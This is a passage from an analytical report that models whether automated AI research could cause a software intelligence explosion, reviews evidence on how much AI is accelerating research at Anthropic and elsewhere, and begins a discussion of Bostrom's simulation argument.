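Now suppose that AI does all the AI research, on a fixed amount of computing hardware, C. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research each unit of computing power can do. The research workforce is then C × A. Substituting this for L gives

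dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Since C is constant, this is the equation from the start of the section with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. Doubling the research effort brings r doublings of efficiency, and every doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort therefore leads to more than one further doubling. If r is below 1, it leads to less than one, and progress slows down.

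Ord notes that Solomonoff and Moravec had already made the same assumption, that the product of research does the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied it to modern AI in 2025, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They start from AI that can do all AI research. Whether this causes a software intelligence explosion then depends on whether r is greater than 1.

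### A worked example

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a follow-up to that work, derives how the time needed to double efficiency changes from one doubling to the next. In the version without experiments, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 0.84. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the second takes 0.84, the third 0.71, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.841), so efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 6.3 times the length of the first doubling.

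If λ and β swap values, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The table compares these two cases with two others, with the length of the first doubling as the unit of time.

| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow a millionfold | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.84 times as long | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
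| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 | 11.2 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | The same length | 10 | 20 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long | 25 | 164 | Never |

If the first doubling takes a year, the system in the first row becomes a million times as efficient in about six years, while the one in the last row takes more than 150 years. In Jones's model, ideas getting harder to find can slow growth but cannot stop it, so even the slow system keeps improving.

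The first two rows have the same r but different values of p. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, and how sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β.

These papers are easy to misread because some of them use r for what this report calls p. Ord's r is the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Davidson and Houlden's r is the ratio, and their p is the extent to which having more AI researchers work in parallel speeds up progress. The threshold for acceleration is 1 for both meanings of r, so a reader can confuse them without noticing, even though their values can differ. For the system in the first row, one is 1.25 and the other is 1.5.

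Davidson and Houlden also count computing power for experiments as an input to research. If that input accounts for half the total and cannot grow, the effective value of λ halves. The r in the first row then falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and there is no explosion.

### Why the length of the loop matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain in efficiency sped up research as soon as somebody thought of it. But somebody has to design, build and train the improved system before it can contribute. Ord compares this with the howl from a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. We can't hear steps that short, so a smooth curve describes them well enough. One cycle of AI building better AI, however, might take months or years.

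Whether improvement is continuous or comes in steps affects whether growth can reach infinity. Suppose that p is 2 and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, A is infinite at time 1. Now suppose that improvement comes in steps, one per unit of time, and that each step adds A^2 to A. The first six values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows very quickly, but it remains finite after any finite number of steps.

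Ord calls the time one pass through the loop takes the generation time. He proves that a step-by-step process has singular growth if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno, whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. Second, the gains must add up to infinity.

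To prove this, suppose first that only finitely many steps fit in before a given date. A is then still finite on that date, because each step added a finite amount. If infinitely many steps fit in but their gains add up to a finite total, A never exceeds its starting value plus that total. If infinitely many steps fit in and the sum of their gains is infinite, A passes every finite level before that date.

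Neither condition can make up for the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth trip round the loop takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but it never reaches infinity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. These gains have no finite total, but the times add up to about 101 units, so A reaches infinity within that time.

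Shrinking doubling times therefore do not guarantee that A becomes infinite in finite time. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, ..., each step multiplies A by more than the last, so the average time per doubling falls towards zero even though every step takes equally long. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might wrongly conclude that A was about to become infinite.

Solomonoff's series, in which computers design faster computers and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, meets both conditions. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he called the end of this process the "Infinity Point". In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he placed the arrival of self-improving AI somewhere between 1991 and 2045.

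Suppose instead that a new generation takes at least 3 months to design and build, however fast computers become. Growth then never reaches infinity, but it would still transform the world. Solomonoff's first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, but every later one now takes 3 months. At the 4-year mark, where the original series reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are 512 times as fast, and 10 years from the start they are about 540 million times as fast. Without help from AI, computers would have doubled in speed every 2 years and become 32 times as fast over the same 10 years.

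The same floor also determines when the continuous equation stops being reliable. If the first doubling takes a year for the system in the first row of the worked example, and each trip round the loop again takes at least 3 months, the equation implies that after eight doublings, about 4.7 years from the start, the next doubling will take only 3 months, the minimum for a single trip. From then on, the equation lets new gains speed up research before anyone has built a system that has them. It reaches infinity at 6.3 years, after it has stopped describing the system.

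Davidson and Houlden look at one version of this problem, the time needed to train each new AI model. They assume that training runs must become half as long whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, and that AI developers use one doubling of efficiency to shorten them. Without retraining, progress in the worked example becomes twice as fast after four doublings, and the mathematical model reaches infinity after 6.3 initial doubling times. With retraining, it takes five doublings, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the mathematical model reaches infinity after 7.7 initial doubling times. That delay is modest, but the calculation assumes that training can always get shorter, whereas Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

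Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, designing a better way to train a large model takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the surrounding software that gives a model its instructions and tools) in seconds. But the quickest loops change only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements if the rest, such as the underlying model, stays the same.

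### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the first equation, p has no value that produces growth faster than exponential without also producing infinity. A different equation does:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Suppose that A and an exponential that multiplies by 10 in each unit of time both start at 10 and initially grow at the same rate. After one unit, the exponential has reached 100 and A about 520. After two, the exponential is at 1,000 and A at about 25 million. After three, the exponential is at 10,000 and A at about 10^20. This is called doubly exponential growth because the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. A eventually outruns every exponential, yet it is finite at every date. Moravec found the same behaviour in 2003, but when he squared the logarithm in his growth equation, growth again reached infinity in finite time.

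Kurzweil preferred this equation to any with a power above 1. As Ord recounts, he thought it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. He argued that progress depends on the number of AI researchers, A, and on how much each one contributes. If working alongside others makes each slightly more productive, in proportion to the logarithm of their number, the total is A × log(A). He also believed that doubly exponential growth was already visible in the shrinking doubling times on his hardware chart.

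The chart cannot show which equation is right, because doubling times also fall when growth is heading to infinity. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question unless we already know the form of the equation. Suppose an AI system's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the time in months. This never reaches infinity, though many people would take those three months as a sign of singular growth.

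With continuous equations, growth of this intermediate kind looks like a rare exception, because the formula has to fall in a very narrow range. Ord admits that a little duplicated effort, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily push it out of that range. When improvement comes in steps, however, intermediate growth is the normal kind. Any loop in which each step multiplies A by more than the last will outgrow every exponential, but it can be singular only if the time per step also shrinks towards zero quickly enough. This is Ord's strongest reason for thinking that models borrowed from economics make singular growth look too easy.

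Ord points out that AI could be dangerous even if it sped up AI research by a constant factor of ten. This would not change the shape of the curve of progress, but the world would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### What happens in place of infinity

Modellers use equations that go to infinity without expecting infinite growth, just as biologists use exponential growth to describe a colony of bacteria until its food runs low. Human population growth is a closer parallel. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population grew faster the larger it became, as it would if p were about 2. That equation fit most of the period well but was wrong about the end of it.

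Such an equation can be useful if it holds over a large range of capability, even for a short time. In the worked example, efficiency rises a thousandfold in the first 5.2 units of time and another thousandfold in the next 0.9. If the real process then levelled off, just before the equation reaches infinity, the equation would still have correctly predicted a millionfold rise.

Davidson and Houlden's model puts a ceiling on software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches 0 at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.5, as in the worked example, and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, r falls by 0.05 per doubling and reaches 1 after ten. By then efficiency has risen a thousandfold, and a doubling takes about a third as long as the first one did. Progress then slows, although two-thirds of the possible doublings remain. Davidson and Houlden concede that this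 way of lowering r is very specific and could be too generous or too strict.

Ord doubts that an explosion would have to continue until intelligence reaches its physical limit. It could stop much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or because the systems become too complicated to improve. Together with a minimum generation time, this suggests four stages. Human researchers first produce exponential growth at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a machine's pace, and finally it levels off. On this view, a model with singular growth could fit the second stage well but be a poor guide to the other three.

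The average number of tasks an AI completes between mistakes could really become infinite. An AI that makes one mistake in every 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that makes one mistake in a million is 99.9999% reliable. If it stopped making mistakes altogether, the average would be infinite, but its reliability would only have risen to 100%. Ord makes a similar point about the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, which the nonprofit METR uses to evaluate AI. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be bad at learning from experience or at having original ideas.

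### Efficiency and intelligence

In the model with fully automated research, A is efficiency. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the speed, without any of them having to be more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably include improving both efficiency and intelligence. Even so, he says that nobody using this model has yet modelled an intelligence explosion.

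When an improvement makes AI more capable, Davidson and Houlden ask how many extra copies of the old AI would have sped up research by the same amount. An improvement that has the same effect as doubling the number of copies counts as one doubling of software. This lets them measure all software improvements with a single number, though they call the assumptions behind the conversion speculative.

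The conversion works only if enough copies of a weaker researcher can always replace a stronger one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that they can't. Jones's equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Duplicated effort would raise the number required, but some number would always be enough. Tadepalli finds this implausible, probably rightly, since a thousand people who don't see what is wrong with an experiment may be no more useful than ten.

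He therefore treats AI research as a large collection of tasks, some of which AI can do while the rest require people. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. The tasks depend on one another, so doing a lot of one only partly makes up for neglecting another.

This limits what efficiency can achieve by itself. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited efficiency would raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. The tasks left to people would prevent any further increase. Greater capability isn't enough by itself either. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and each gets less.

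An explosion in his model therefore requires two conditions. The first is the familiar one that λ must be greater than β, which applies if efficiency rises in proportion to the general level of AI technology. Second, the share of tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, that share has to fall by more than about a sixth each time the technology doubles. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking at that pace.

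Ord's lower bound and Tadepalli's second condition are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. If AI can already do every research task as well as people can, whether progress accelerates depends only on r. If some tasks still need people, an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but does not guarantee one.

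## What the evidence shows about AI speeding up AI research

AI companies can now measure how much of their own research AI does, and outsiders have begun to measure how much faster AI is improving. Neither measurement is enough by itself to establish whether the loop could sustain an explosion on a fixed stock of computers. An explosion would require r to be above 1 once AI does the research, and it would also require that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, holds the research up.

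### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. Before the company launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, AI wrote only a few percent of the code that engineers added to its codebase. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of it. This figure counts only approved code, not everything Claude writes, but it doesn't measure who decided what the code should do.

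In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines doesn't measure their quality. Staff also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

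The share of all research work that AI does is more informative than the share of code it writes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or see which tasks remain to be automated.

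Tadepalli's model, in which tasks that only people can do limit total research output, gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. If AI did 26% of the tasks infinitely fast and people did the rest unaided, output could rise to at most about 2.2 times its old level. If AI did 1%, the limit would be about 1.03 times. The real limit is probably higher, because people also use AI on the tasks they still supervise closely.

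OpenAI told METR that it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google told METR that it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Neither statement gives an amount. OpenAI published its own account of research acceleration in September 2026, but Tadepalli points out that each developer reports different statistics, and that nobody knows whether these statistics matter for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

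Claude is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

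Anthropic also tested models' judgement directly. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked various models for a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Anthropic selected both sets of moments by how well the researcher had done, so neither shows how often a model would beat a researcher's typical decision.

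### How much faster progress has become

When researchers produce eight times as much code, their research output grows by less than that, because they also have to choose experiments and interpret results. Thomas Kwa of METR derived a formula for the effect on total output (METR, 2026). If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then in the simplest case their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula gives about 2.7 if extra code is a poor substitute for the other work and about 2.9 if it is a good one. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the calculation treats each additional line of code as being as useful as the earlier ones.

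To measure the pace of progress itself, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, staffing and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as before. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

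*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that judgement very uncertain. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

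*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Part of that progress comes from training models on more computers, which better researchers do not speed up, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Improving software takes experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

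Others give very different estimates of how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that speeding up researchers fivefold would be enough to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, which Greenblatt thought far too high. Because these estimates differ so much, nobody can reliably infer the speed of progress from how productive staff feel, and staff may also misjudge their own productivity.

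### The sceptics' best case

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to do their work when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. METR (2025) also ran an AI agent on a small set of the tasks, and its code often passed all automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that project maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark. A model's benchmark scores can therefore improve much more than its usefulness to the people who use it.

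The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) ran a follow-up but had trouble getting a fair sample. Some developers declined to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This was mainly because they now expected so much from AI, though METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR concluded that its new estimate of the benefit was probably too low.

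Self-reports are still weak evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing of the questions.

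Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. AI wrote almost none of Anthropic's code at the time, so automated research had little to do with that speedup, and other causes could also account for part of the latest rise.

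Epoch AI also compared four measures of AI progress and found that progress had sped up on three. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to do better. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, although Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. METR's estimate is also limited in the kinds of work it covers, because it applies to well-specified tasks, which do not include choosing a research direction.

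Outsiders cannot check much of the case for acceleration at Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that public models alone also fit a single jump in progress with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, a possibility that only the scores of unreleased models rule out.

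The objection that matters most for the intelligence explosion concerns computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. But companies also use computers for experiments, and a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy more of them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experimental computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, if experimental computing power stays on its old trend, labour has to rise 5.3-fold to make progress 2.5 times as fast. If the company also doubles its experimental computing power relative to that trend, a threefold rise is enough.

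Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra computing power is counted. AI may still be the reason the company bought the computers. But in a software intelligence explosion the stock of hardware is fixed, so the part of the speed-up that came from extra computing power would not be available. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, but by an uncertain amount. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were closer to 1.3 or 3 than to 2.

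### Whether each doubling pays for the next

A doubling of the pace is compatible with an r above or below 1. The value of r depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured for several industries in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020). Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold rise in the research needed to keep chips improving comes from that paper. Even when returns diminish that steeply, r can be above 1. Between 1971 and 2014 the capacity of chips doubled about 21 times, while yearly research effort doubled just over four times, so r was about 5. Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as people, so the value for labour alone would be lower.

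The most cited estimates of r for AI software come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. They used historical data on the efficiency of AI in three fields and measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. An earlier study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) gave a lower figure. Tadepalli's newer estimate is based mainly on the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance.

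| Estimate of r | Basis | Central value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running and training AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The interval for Ho and Whitfill's third field is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

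If AI does all the research, Tadepalli's range for r, 0.45 to 2.52, allows progress either to speed up or to slow down. Suppose λ is 0.75, as in the worked example of Jones's model, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. If r is 2.52, each doubling takes 27% less time than the last, and efficiency rises a thousandfold in 16 months. If r is 0.45, each doubling takes almost twice as long as the last, and a thousandfold rise takes about 240 years. The central value of 1.07 is so close to the threshold of 1 that it gives almost no reason to expect progress to speed up rather than slow down.

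Chan and colleagues draw a more dramatic conclusion from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and within about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

That timetable assumes a λ of 1.40, above the maximum of 1 in Jones's model. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. If r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes almost two years with a λ of 1, and two and a half years with a λ of 0.75. The explosion still happens because r is unchanged, but people have more time to respond.

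The estimates of r could also be too high. Researchers and computing power grew together over the period they cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when a developer trains a model with a lot of computing power and small ones otherwise. r would then be lower than the historical estimates if hardware stayed fixed. But the estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and because a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

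Tadepalli handles that last point by estimating separate returns for efficiency and capability. For efficiency, he found that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates, measured in doublings, is 1.07. The efficiency figure is very uncertain. One of the studies he used found that almost all the gains from 2012 to 2023 depended on training at ever larger scales, and that improvements that work at any scale made AI only 2.6 times as efficient over the whole period.

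The capability returns measure how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people could do. Tadepalli started from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remained for people. He attributed slightly less than half of the growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to computing power. His estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, so when research effort doubles, the limit that human-only tasks put on research output doubles about three and a half times.

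Tadepalli's central assumptions were more favourable to an explosion than most of the plausible ranges for his inputs. When he drew 200,000 random combinations from those ranges, the median capability return was therefore only 2.01, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past conditions. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

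The capability estimate also measures a task's difficulty for AI only by its length, but a short decision about which result to trust may be harder to automate than a long programming job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic. Of the 170 tasks in the suite it examines, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, and only seven are complex AI research tasks.

### Computing power and data

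Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for this halved r in the worked example. The same adjustment would lower Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to about 0.95, just below the threshold.

Whether a shortage of computing power would hold research back depends on how well extra thinking can make up for it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, gives opposite answers under two assumptions about what researchers need.

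If the computing power researchers need doesn't depend on the size of the models they are trying to improve, labour turns out to be a good substitute for computing power. A company with a million AI researchers and the same computers could design its experiments more carefully, stop the unpromising ones early and learn more from each result. Limited hardware would then slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

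But suppose that researchers learn little about the largest models without experiments of a similar size. The useful measure is then the number of near-full-sized experiments a company can run. If a company can run 100 and the largest models then require ten times as much computing power, it can run only ten. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power this way, labour and computing power looked like complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as implying that a software-driven explosion is impossible under this assumption.

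Better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck by themselves. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a more advanced model on the same computers, and experiments on that model need more computing power. The company can therefore run only about as many full-sized experiments as before.

Neither assumption is obviously right. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. But some ideas, like the transformer, show their value only at large scale. We can't tell from Whitfill and Wu's historical data which assumption is right, because the size of the largest models, the number of researchers and the stock of computers all grew over the same period.

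Data may run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change a model and measure the result. In biology, getting such feedback may take months of laboratory work. A shortage of data could therefore leave AI much better at improving AI than at most other things.

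### Stubborn tasks and slow processes

Like Tadepalli, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek found that tasks which resist automation need not stop an explosion. In their model, presented in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), automating both hardware and software research fast enough could lead to explosive growth despite bottlenecks. But Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow everything else.

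Anthropic has already run into one such task, code review. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human reviewers became the bottleneck. The company now also uses an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. Tasks that are hard to automate can therefore become easier to automate, though people still have to catch the bugs that the automated reviewer misses. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

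Improving AI systems is also a different skill from most of the tasks that AI systems do. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that an AI agent can keep getting better at its work without becoming any better at producing further improvements. A company might automate more tasks every month while each new model contributes no more than the last to the design of its successor.

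Slow processes are the least studied friction. The longest is probably the main training run, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on how much such delays would matter, but their projection suggests why they might. The time it takes efficiency to double starts at 4.5 months and falls to 2.6 months by the third doubling, which is less than a long training run takes today. From then on, developers would have to shorten their training runs or find most improvements in some other way.

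Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training lets them reach the same level of ability sooner. How far this could go is unknown, as is the length of the minimum generation time that Ord expects.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful missing number is how fast the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. In Tadepalli's simulation, learning this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli had to infer the rate partly from the prices of publicly available models. A developer could measure it directly by recording how much computing power each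 new model needs to reach the same score on the same tasks, as long as the tasks do not become too easy. This is a growing problem, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they rise.

A company could test Whitfill and Wu's two assumptions by giving similar teams, human or AI, the same problem but very different amounts of computing power, and measuring how far extra researchers made up for smaller experiments. It would then have to try the best ideas on a full-sized model, because the dispute is about whether findings from small experiments hold at full size. The test would be expensive, but it would separate the effect of experiment size from the effect of the number of researchers, which is impossible with the historical record.

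AI companies already have other useful data. Chan and colleagues ask how developers divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, since estimates of r depend on that division. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates computing power. If it also released its 378 task categories and their ratings, outsiders could see whether AI is taking over the hard tasks or only the easy ones, and how quickly. METR has seen much more of Anthropic's internal evidence than the public has, but the company withheld most of the important parts, saying they could help other developers move faster.

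## The simulation argument and its assumptions

The simulation argument relies on an assumption about consciousness, rough estimates of future computing power and a short formula, because nobody can count the simulations that other civilizations have run.

### From brains to computers

The simulation argument assumes substrate independence, the idea that a mind can run on many kinds of material, not only living nerve cells. Bostrom needed only the weaker claim that a computer would have experiences if it copied the computations of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. This claim does not require every machine that behaves like a person to be conscious. It also allows brain chemicals to affect experience, as long as they do so only by affecting the brain's computations.

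Bostrom then estimated how much computation it would take to simulate everything that people have ever thought and felt. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second for each brain. The low figure for the brain is scaled up from the computation needed to reproduce the function of a piece of the retina, which engineers had already done. The high figure is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. He gave the total as 10^33 to 10^36 operations.

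He used an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. If simulating the complete mental history of humankind takes 10^36 operations, this computer could run a million such simulations every second. At the low estimate of 10^33 operations, it could run a billion.

Bostrom's multiplication is wrong. His four numbers give 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations, about 15 times what he wrote, which reduces the number of histories that could be simulated each second to between 67,000 and 67 million. The error is too small to affect his argument much, since he allowed for errors of several orders of magnitude.

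The total covers only brains, because Bostrom thought that simulating their surroundings would add little to it. Simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in a highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looked through a microscope. But they might have to simulate computers down to every logic element, because people rely on a computer's unseen workings to get results they can check.

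### The formula

Bostrom's formula for the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to become technologically mature, which Bostrom calls "posthuman". f_I is the fraction of mature civilizations interested in running ancestor simulations, and N is the average number that each interested civilization runs. Their product is the number of simulated histories for every original one, and the 1 in the denominator counts the original.

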